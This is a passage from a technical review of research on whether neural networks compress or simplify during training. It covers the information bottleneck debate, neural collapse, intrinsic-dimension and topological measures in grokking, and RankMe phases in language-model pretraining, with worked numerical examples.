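Their experiment used all 4,096 strings of 12 bits as inputs, so H(X) was 12 bits. The label was a yes-or-no answer carrying about 1 bit of information, and depended only on which of 64 groups the input belonged to. A layer could therefore discard much of the input without losing information about the label. If the groups were equally large, 6 bits would be enough to identify the input's group.

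The networks had up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units. Each unit used the tanh activation function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. Two inputs counted as identical for a layer if each unit's output fell into the same bin for both inputs.

In 50 networks trained with SGD and no weight decay, I(T;Y) rose during the first few hundred epochs. I(X;T) then fell for most of the remaining training, which lasted up to about 10,000 epochs. The norms of the weights grew significantly during training, so the networks became more complex as measured by weight norm while becoming simpler as measured by I(X;T).

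Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to gradient noise. At around epoch 350, the average gradient became smaller than its fluctuations between batches, and they argued that the weights then diffused at random, constrained to keep the training error low. Compression did not always help. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost information about the label as well as the input, which they compared to overfitting.

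### The objection: saturation and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression with tanh units in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), but it disappeared when they switched to ReLU. They explained the difference using a single unit that multiplies a random input by a weight and applies tanh.

Four bins, divided at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, are enough to show the effect. The inputs here follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

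| Weight | Inputs in the two outer bins | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.81 | 50% | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 96% | 1.26 bits |
| 100 | 99.6% | 1.04 bits |

As the weight grows, the outputs first spread over all four bins and then saturate near −1 and 1. The measured information rises and then falls, but the unit discards no information, because its exact output identifies the input at every weight. With ReLU and bins of a fixed width, the measured information keeps rising because positive outputs have no upper limit.

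The bins are used only to measure the network. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is generally infinite. Saxe and colleagues also describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different measured information.

They tested the rest of the theory as well:

- **Noise.** Networks trained on the full dataset at each step, which removes gradient noise, compressed about as much as networks trained with SGD.
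- **Generalization.** Linear networks generalized well without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted.
- **Irrelevant inputs.** When only 30 of 100 inputs mattered, a linear network lost information about the other 70. But it did so while it was learning the useful inputs, and its total information about the input showed no compression phase.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

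According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review site that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Another group later tested the disputed ReLU example with a new estimator and saw both phases.

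Later experiments gave conflicting results on compression. Lorenzen and colleagues cite a 2020 review in which six studies found a compression phase, six didn't and nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted the bins to the activations and found compression in some networks whose units don't saturate. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which ReLU networks compressed when trained with weight decay but not without it.

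Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate the information by using networks that round their activations to a small number of levels during training. Because the rounding is part of the computation, they could calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, but the earlier ones did not. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. Networks with many units per layer lost no information even at low precision.

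Binning does not fully explain the original result, but training does not always include a compression phase. A falling I(X;T) during a run is weak evidence of simplification unless it persists with different bins and estimators.

Sakamoto and Sato connect the dispute to a property that is easier to measure. They add noise of variance σ² to the rescaled activations and prove that

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

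where V is the average squared distance of an activation from the mean of its class. If the activations of each class gather tightly around their mean, the layer can keep little information beyond the label. The bound still depends on the chosen noise, but V does not.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this clustering in three families of image classifiers on seven datasets. They kept training after the error on the training images had reached almost zero, and found four changes in the last hidden layer and the output weights:

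1. The activations of each class shrink toward their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The whole pattern is called neural collapse. With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and the cosine is −0.5. With ten, it is −0.11, an angle of about 96°.

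The usual measure of the first change is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means. Suppose one class has activations of 1 and 3, and another has 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8. The variance within each class is 1 and the variance between the means is 9, so the ratio is 0.11. If the activations move to 1.9, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.1, the ratio falls to 0.001. If the original activations all shrink tenfold instead, the ratio stays at 0.11.

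To measure the second change, one can track how much the lengths of the class means vary relative to their average length, and how far the cosines between pairs of class means are from −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The fourth can be measured by the share of inputs that the network assigns to a class other than the one with the nearest mean.

#### Does collapse help generalization?

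Papyan and colleagues report that test error fell and resistance to adversarial attacks rose as collapse progressed. However, their training schedule twice cut the learning rate tenfold, which can lower test error by itself.

Sakamoto and Sato prove that the test error has an upper bound that shrinks as the within-class variance on unseen data falls. They also prove, for a certain type of network trained with squared error, that the training loss becomes small after about 1/η steps but collapse can take about 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The second timescale is the same as that of the drift from weight decay described earlier. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the within-class variance of the training images, rescaled as above, fell as test accuracy rose, and both changes came sooner with stronger weight decay.

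That agreement doesn't show that collapse causes generalization, because weight decay could cause both. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested whether collapse is necessary by training an image classifier, ResNet-18, with an extra loss term that rewards spread-out classes. Their measure of within-class spread fell briefly, then rose for the rest of training, but test accuracy was as high as in the ordinary run. So a network can generalize without collapsing, at least on that task.

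They also found a different order of events from Sakamoto and Sato. In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, the classes began to cluster during memorization, well before test accuracy rose. The two studies used different tasks and slightly different measures, so the timing may depend on either.

Han and colleagues argue that flatness matters more. The curvature measure they used, which doesn't change when units are rescaled, fell sharply only when generalization began. When they rewarded high curvature throughout training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% instead of 78%. This is weaker evidence than the collapse experiment because the reward works only while the network is uncertain about its answers. It therefore directly opposes the ordinary loss, and that conflict alone could lower accuracy.

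*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. One possible reason is that a network trained to separate animals from vehicles, for example, may merge cats and dogs into one point, so its activations can't be used to tell them apart later.

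#### Removing late layers during training

Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, use the first signs of clustering to decide which layers to remove. They don't wait for full neural collapse. Their method has four steps:

1. After each epoch, compute the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at every layer, using a fixed 5% of the training data.
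2. Compare each layer's ratio with its value after the first epoch. If it has risen, the layer probably extracts features. If it has fallen, the layer mainly compresses them.
3. Wait until these labels have stayed the same for 15 epochs.
4. Remove the compressing layers at the end of the network, attach a simple output layer and continue training.

Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the method removed 35–94% of the weights after 8–52% of the planned epochs. The smaller networks had a slightly better average accuracy rank than the full ones (1.86 versus 2.86), but the difference was not statistically significant.

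These results show that the networks had more layers than they needed, but not that clustering made those layers unnecessary, since Sciandra and colleagues also trained the shortened networks from scratch and many did well. The epoch at which they cut the layers usually made little difference, though cutting too late could leave the new output layer undertrained. In another variant, they fixed the output weights in the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse produces. This variant had the worst average rank, 6.48, so imposing the simpler geometry did not reproduce any benefit of reaching it through training.

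### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe a cloud of activations. It can be estimated for any such cloud, whereas neural collapse requires classes. Points along a curled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire bends through a 128-dimensional space. Effective rank would count every direction the wire bends into.

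The TwoNN estimator uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d), where d is the dimension. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

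The estimate of d is the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to a plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. Here F is the share of points with a ratio up to μ. For example, five points might have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 and 4.0.

| μ | F | ln μ | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.262 | 0.511 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 1.609 |

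The last point drops out because the logarithm is infinite where F is 1. The slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns (1.855) divided by the sum of the squares of ln μ (0.921), which gives a dimension of about 2.0.

The estimator uses only ratios of distances, so scaling the whole cloud doesn't change the estimate. The estimator can also miss neural collapse, because once every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, shrinking all the clusters by the same factor leaves those ratios unchanged.

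#### Intrinsic dimension during grokking

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, trained 16 small transformers on modular division with different amounts of data and weight decay. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations on held-out examples. When a network grokked, this dimension dropped suddenly as accuracy rose. Each network's lowest dimension averaged 8.5 among those that grokked and 16.2 among those that hadn't generalized after 40,000 steps.

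In some runs, the dimension rose briefly at the start of grokking before falling below its earlier level. Brown and colleagues saw this spike only when training data was scarce and grokking came late, for example with 15% of the data and a weight decay of 0.01. Someone who measured the dimension only at grokking onset could mistake the spike for evidence that generalization makes the activations more complex. The dimension reaches its final value only later, as effective rank does in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*.

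*Less is More* (2025) reports that, in experiments on addition modulo 197, the dimension of the training activations rose over the first few thousand steps in every run. It later fell substantially in the runs that grokked, but stayed mostly flat in the two that didn't, which had 10% and 15% of the data. In this setting, the successful runs could be identified from this fall without any held-out examples.

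But a lower dimension is not always better. When Brown and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasing dropout or weight decay, the last layer's dimension kept falling even after the regularization was strong enough to reduce test accuracy. The highest dimension reached in any layer, always one near the input, also fell. The best classifiers combined a high dimension in an early layer with a low one in the last.

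### Loops in the embedding

A network that adds by treating numbers as angles should arrange its representations of those numbers in closed loops. Plotting the embeddings in two dimensions can show a circle, but projecting them from a high-dimensional space can also distort their shape. Persistent homology can detect loops in the full space.

The method connects all pairs of points within a distance ε of each other and gradually increases ε. A loop appears when the connections form a closed ring and disappears when further connections fill it in. The difference between the values of ε at which these happen is the loop's persistence. For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the loop appears at ε = 1, when the sides connect, and disappears at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect, so its persistence is about 0.41. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a persistence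 of about 1.21. Loops in a random cloud of points usually have low persistence.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured loops in the embeddings of small transformers learning modular addition. With modulus 197, the persistence of the most persistent loop stayed at about 0.08 during memorization and rose to 0.20–0.25 as the network generalized. A network without attention showed a larger rise, to 0.29–0.35. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a similar rise, to well above the level for random points.

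In the same runs, the intrinsic dimension climbed to 20–25 during memorization and fell to about 5 at grokking. Tang and colleagues write that the loop becomes apparent only after this fall, but in a figure caption they describe the two changes as simultaneous. They measured the dimension in the second layer and the loops in the embedding, so their results can't show which change came first within a single layer.

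In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did, a gap of only two checkpoints. In the network without attention, the two changed at about the same time. Neither result is evidence that loops could give early warning of grokking.

As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformers still grokked and formed loops. With 20% or more, they memorized the examples but did not generalize within 60,000 steps. The correlation between topology and test accuracy largely disappeared in those runs, as expected, because test accuracy hardly varied. The loops also weakened, which is more informative because it shows that memorization alone doesn't produce them.

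The loops reflect the circular structure of modular addition, so they are a poor general test of simplification. In networks trained on handwritten digits, Tang and colleagues found no dominant loop and no sharp change. The total persistence of all loops rose to a peak between steps 25,000 and 50,000, then slowly declined.

### Errors in dimension estimates

The number of sampled inputs can change a dimension estimate even if the network stays the same. A ribbon 1 unit long and 0.01 wide looks like a line when sampled at 20 points, because neighbours are about 0.05 apart. With 10,000 points, they are about 0.001 apart, and the ribbon looks like a surface. There is also random error, roughly 1/√n of the estimate for n points, or 10% for 100 points and 2% for 2,000. Estimates are harder in high dimensions, since halving the distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions takes about a million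 times as many points. A fall in the estimate is worth trusting only if it also appears with half the points.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate the dimension estimate. Suppose ten coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and an eleventh has a standard deviation of 1,000. Among 100 points, the typical gap between adjacent points along the eleventh is about 25, while the other ten together add a distance of only about 4.5. The nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the eleventh coordinate, and the estimate will be much closer to 1 than to 11. If such a coordinate grows during training, the dimension seems to fall even though the other ten are unchanged. Such outliers also lower the effective rank of activations, including in language models. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating the estimate after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation at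 one reference checkpoint, and again without the largest coordinates.

In a simple feedforward network, the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone. Yet estimates typically rise through the early layers before falling. Brown and colleagues attribute the rise to estimator error, because a layer can change which points are neighbours without adding degrees of freedom. They therefore rely on trends and comparisons instead of exact values.

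A late fall at a single layer could have the same cause. One control is to apply a reversible transformation to the saved activations, such as stretching some coordinates or passing them all through tanh, and run the estimator again. If this produces a fall as large as the one seen in training, the estimator alone could account for the fall in training.

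## Compression phases in language-model pretraining

A network learning modular addition sees the same few thousand examples at every step, so its training loss can reach its minimum and stay there. A language model in pretraining reads most of its text only once, and its loss keeps falling, quickly at first and then slowly and smoothly. Because there is no plateau to study, researchers look for a reversal, in which a measure of complexity changes direction while the loss continues to fall. The small dip in the LLC during stage LM3 was one example, and larger models show clearer ones.

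A reversal alone is weak evidence that simplification helps. Almost everything about a model changes between early and late checkpoints, so any measure with a steady trend will correlate with improving skills. A stricter test is to compare separate models with the same loss and check whether the simpler ones do better on other tasks.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They ran about 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage, which the model uses to predict the next token. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these activations give the variance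 along each independent direction. Li and colleagues summarized them with two numbers:

- **RankMe** is the effective rank calculated from these eigenvalues instead of from singular values.
- **Eigenvalue decay** is the exponent α in the approximation that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^−α. With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance.

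The eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activation matrix, so a dominant direction lowers RankMe more than it lowers the effective rank used for weights. For example, singular values of (8, 1, 1, 1) give an effective rank of 2.4 but a RankMe of 1.3.

In both families, the loss fell almost without interruption while RankMe went down, up and down again:

| Phase | RankMe | What the model was doing |
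|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly | Producing repetitive text while the learning rate was still rising |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Matching the statistics of short phrases more closely |
| Compression | Falls again | Improving at factual questions |

The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers and with other datasets and sample sizes. It may continue beyond three phases, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

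To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues trained a small linear model with cross-entropy. The model first separates the most frequent classes, then its representation expands as it becomes more confident about them, and it separates rare classes last. If there are fewer dimensions than classes, the model has to reuse existing directions for the rare ones, and directions that are already strong grow fastest. The variance therefore becomes concentrated and RankMe falls. The compression phase disappeared when every class was equally frequent, when there were enough dimensions, or when the loss was squared error. Language models meet the frequency and dimension conditions for compression, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

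In this small model, RankMe falls because the strongest direction outgrows the second strongest, which doesn't have to shrink. A compression phase in RankMe can therefore occur without any part of the representation disappearing.

### Which skills improved in which phase

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token by finding the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counting what came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of those stretches were at most five tokens long. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities measures how closely a language model follows the counts of short phrases in its training data. Li and colleagues call this distributional memorization, although it doesn't require the model to have stored any particular passage.

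The correlation rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short phrases during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression.

The first half of that account agrees with a much broader survey. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other kinds of language model. The models' predictions first correlated best with single-word frequencies, then with two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones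 fell, and it fell further in larger models. The pattern was nearly identical across random seeds. However, the correlations peaked one after another, which doesn't suggest a single switch from memorizing to generalizing.

The second half is less secure. The sudden rise on TriviaQA may partly come from the scoring. A model gets credit on a multiple-choice test for ranking the right option first, but a free-form answer scores nothing until all of it is right, so steady progress can look abrupt. Li and colleagues also inferred the role of long-range dependencies from the kind of questions asked, without measuring it directly.

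Within each run, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe (−0.62 to −0.89), so more accurate checkpoints tended to have more concentrated activations. But accuracy also improved during expansion, when RankMe was rising, so the sign of the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### The weaker directions still matter

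If compression made most directions unnecessary, a model should work with only the strongest ones. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ by keeping or removing the directions with the most variance:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
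| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

When restricted to its top 10 directions, OLMo-2-7B scored below the 0.25 accuracy expected from guessing on SciQ's four-option questions. Removing only those directions barely reduced its accuracy.

The model can thus do this task almost as well without its highest-variance directions, and the information it needs is spread over the many lower-variance ones. A low RankMe therefore doesn't mean that a model needs only a few directions. Finding out whether the lower-variance directions became less important during compression would require running the same test on checkpoints from before and after that phase.

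### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning move RankMe in opposite directions

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues followed RankMe through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model built on Llama 3.1:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example instructions and responses, raised RankMe.
2. Direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of responses that people have ranked, raised it further.
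3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, lowered it.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, compressed the model and made its answers more reliable but less varied. Li and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem in a mathematics competition and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. With 16 answers per problem, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before. With 256, it did worse, presumably because its answers had become too similar to include some rarer solutions.

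### Pretraining as lossy compression

RankMe describes the shape of the activations but not what information they carry. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revived the claim by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby that networks first gain information about the answer and then lose information about the input, and tested it on language models. Sorting every unit's output into bins, as in the original experiment, would take far too much memory, so they used a different estimate:

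1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
3. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample and compute their entropy, which is high if the activations point in many directions.
4. Do the same separately for each input token, such as every occurrence of "the". The average entropy within these groups, subtracted from the overall entropy, gives the information that the activations carry about the input.
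5. Group the activations by the token that follows instead, which gives the information about the output.

They averaged the results over all layers and also grouped the activations by sequences of two, three and four tokens. Because the method doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, growing activations can't produce the saturation effect that Saxe and colleagues found with tanh units. Halving the number of random directions changed the values but not the overall pattern.

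Conklin and colleagues call a representation optimally compressed if it carries as much information about the output as about the input. This simplifies the exact limit, which depends on how predictable the text is and can require more information about the input than about the output. They could not compute the exact limit for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

The ratio can also approach 1 for a reason unrelated to learning. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each group would contain a single activation, whether grouped by the preceding or the following text. The two amounts of information would then be equal in any network. Models did come closest to the limit with longer sequences, and Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy. They suggest another explanation for the pattern, that long stretches of preceding and following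 text have nearly the same statistics.

#### Which models approached the limit

In the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model, information about the output rose first. As the loss began to level off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved toward 1. Other models differed:

| Model | Behaviour late in pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo2, 32B and 7B | Approached the limit |
| OLMo2, 1B | Oscillated and moved slowly away from it |
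| SmolLM2, 1.7B | Expanded and compressed, but did not approach it |
| Pythia, 1.4B | Expanded, then compressed |
| Pythia, 6.9B | Still expanding |

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion weights struggle to compress. The Pythia results don't fit a simple size threshold, because the smaller Pythia model compressed and the larger one did not. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the Pythia models seeing only about 7.5% as much text as the small OLMo2 model, which they say was little enough for the 1.4-billion-weight model to compress but too little for the larger one to finish expanding.

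Whether the larger Pythia model appears to compress also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues reported a compression phase in Pythia models of that size, using the last layer and the final token of each passage. Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers and tokens and ignored vector length. A claim that a language model "compressed" should name the measure, since two reasonable measures can give different results for the same run.

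#### Does closeness to the limit predict test scores?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The single-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score. Information about the input alone had a correlation of −0.38, and information about the output had almost none (0.08). The ratio did not predict instruction following (0.07).

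This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one run, because the models are separate. But the models weren't matched for loss, training data or later fine-tuning, and models from one family share much of their training recipe. A model trained on more and better text could have both a higher ratio and higher scores. The amount of information about which responses people prefer predicted scores better, with a correlation of 0.76, and in some families fine-tuning raises that amount without changing the compression much.

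### When a new ability appears

A language model can improve abruptly at particular skills even when its overall loss curve is smooth. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for delayed generalization in grammar in models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. They tested whether the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches".

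Pretraining has no ready-made division into training and test examples of grammar, so the study counted a pair as exposed if the phrase that decides the answer ("this sketch" or "this sketches") occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. In the 60-million-weight model, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs, depending on the seed and the kind of grammar. The training loss fell smoothly throughout.

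The lag was rarely as long when the groups were random divisions of the same sizes, so group size doesn't explain it. Word frequency might explain it, since a phrase made of common words is more likely to occur in the training text and may also be easier to judge. The five kinds of grammar were also selected from the benchmark's 67. Muckatira and colleagues dropped all but six, including those that the models learned too early or never learned, and then excluded one of the six because it showed no lag.

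Two measures moved in opposite directions. The number of bits needed to encode the deciding phrases, using the model's predictions, fell mostly during the lag and then levelled off. This is the model's loss on those phrases, so the fall means the model learned to predict them better, not that the network became simpler. For the second measure, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted each ungrammatical sentence's activation from that of its grammatical partner and computed the effective rank of the differences. This rank rose after generalization, so the model came to represent the distinction in more directions. All of this happened within the first 200 million tokens, so the rise may be part of the early expansion that Li and colleagues saw in larger models.

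#### The output layer can delay the evidence

When an ability appears also depends on where in the model one looks for it. A language model's output layer, or readout, turns the last hidden activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it too has to be learned. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By the end of that period, tokens with related meanings, such as the names of animals, have recognizably similar entries in the readout.

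Hidden activations can encode information before the model's output reflects it. For a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", a simple linear classifier could predict almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's activations at step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. Swapping in readouts from other intermediate checkpoints didn't help at that step, so the activations probably had to change too before the model could use this information.

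He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. With each fourfold increase, the readout's features typically peaked about twice as early, moving from step 128 to 64 to 32. Early in training, the fastest version's loss was 1.20 lower than the standard one's, but the final losses were within 0.06 of each other. They ran each setting only once. The readout also made up about 42% of each model's weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

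This complicates any claim about whether simplification came before or after a new ability. A complexity measure might fall after the activations encode the relevant information but before the outputs show it, so it would count as late if the ability is dated by the activations and early if it is dated by the outputs. He and colleagues cite another case in which internal structure formed before the behaviour it supports. *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, examines how masked language models (which fill in missing words) acquire syntax. As its title suggests, the study concerns a period when the loss was dropping, so it is not an example of change at constant loss.

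### Comparing models at the same loss

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effective rank of the output layer, measured as a percentage of its maximum, predicts performance across separate runs. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million weights, varying the amount of text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate.

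The best models usually had a high effective rank, the opposite of what a general preference for simplicity would suggest. But models with nearly equal loss could have very different ranks. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, rank varied from 40% to 80%. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of text closely followed the loss on familiar text and was not consistently related to rank. After fine-tuning on computer code, neither rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance.

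The training settings explain much of the variation in rank. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving the model. Weaker weight decay lowered it substantially, which is surprising because weight decay favours low rank in matrix completion and grokking. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore recommend comparing measures like rank only between models trained with matched settings.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a late fall in rank that seemed harmful. The smallest Pythia models get worse toward the end of pretraining, and in the 14-million-weight model this coincided with a sharp drop in the output layer's rank. An OLMo-style model with nearly the same design and training showed neither change. Another version, trained on less text in smaller batches, gradually lost much of its rank but did not get worse, so low rank alone doesn't cause the decline. Low rank did matter when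 they rounded the weights to fewer bits after training. Rounding badly damaged some of the smallest models, which had performed well before it despite their very low rank.

#### Equal loss, different transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether something other than the loss matters. They trained masked language models on text from artificial sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which generates words from a chain of unseen states), and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They therefore knew the lowest possible loss for each source, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They could also generate unlimited text, which ruled out ordinary overfitting.

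A model that reaches the lowest possible loss predicts every missing word with the correct probability, so all such models have the same outputs on the pretraining task. Liu and colleagues found that they could still differ on other tasks in three situations:

- **Longer training.** Accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had converged.
- **Larger models.** These did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
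- **Different training objectives.** Ordinary training did better than a version with an added objective designed to make the model transfer badly without raising its loss.

The differences remained when Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its activations, so they weren't due only to some models being easier to fine-tune. The researchers also considered an extreme case, a lookup table that stores the correct probabilities and uses them as its internal representation. Its pretraining loss is perfect, but a linear classifier did worse with its representation than with those of trained models.

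Liu and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions of the loss surface did better on the other tasks. They measured flatness by total curvature (the trace of the Hessian), which correlated strongly with performance in all three situations. They also proved that SGD favours flatter solutions in this setting without artificial label noise. A missing word is rarely fully predictable, so the gradients from individual batches stay noisy even at the lowest possible loss. When the predicted probabilities are correct, the average squared gradient of a single example equals the trace of the Hessian, so the entropic term described earlier becomes a penalty on curvature.

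The proof is for SGD, but Liu and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, and Li, Wen and Lyu later showed that Adam with label noise favours a different kind of flatness. The correlation also doesn't show that flatness helps, because longer training could separately produce flatter solutions and more useful features. For a simplified language of nested brackets, Liu and colleagues did prove that the flattest model learns the most useful features, but they say a more general proof would probably need new methods.

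The losses may also not have been quite equal. In the longer-training comparison, the loss was still falling slowly toward its minimum, so some of the gain could come from the last small improvements in prediction. Flatness also isn't one of the measures that reversed direction in Pythia or OLMo. The evidence on flatness supports the idea that models with the same loss can differ in useful ways, but not the idea that a fall in RankMe is the useful difference.

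#### Evidence from larger models and real text

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on real text at large scale don't reach the lowest possible loss, so later work has tested related questions under looser conditions. Some of this work shows that longer pretraining doesn't always make a model transfer better. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations, longer pretraining kept lowering the loss on similar conversations, but the loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. Their models' win rate against models fine-tuned on that other set fell from 14% to 9%. RankMe was rising over these checkpoints. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that excessive pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights and harder to fine-tune. The pretraining loss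 was still falling in these comparisons, so they don't show how models differ at matched loss.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) provide a closer match in *Logic Before Language*. They trained three of four 254-million-weight models on artificial data, then trained all four on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared the models by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and by accuracy on 17 tasks, such as changing word forms and answering questions about a text. They also deleted 40% of each model's weights to see how much accuracy it lost.

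| First round of training | Final perplexity | Accuracy | Relative loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The last two models had the same perplexity but differed by 7.1 percentage points in accuracy. RankMe rose and then fell in all four models, and during the compression phase it was lowest in the model that started with logic. In this pair, the model with more concentrated activations had better skills at equal loss and was also more robust to having weights removed.

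This comparison uses one pair of runs with one seed each. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models given a first round of training reached 80%, which could favour the model that learned the most. Because the two models started with different training data, practice with logic could have improved the skills directly and lowered RankMe as a side effect.

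## Testing whether simplification predicts or causes generalization

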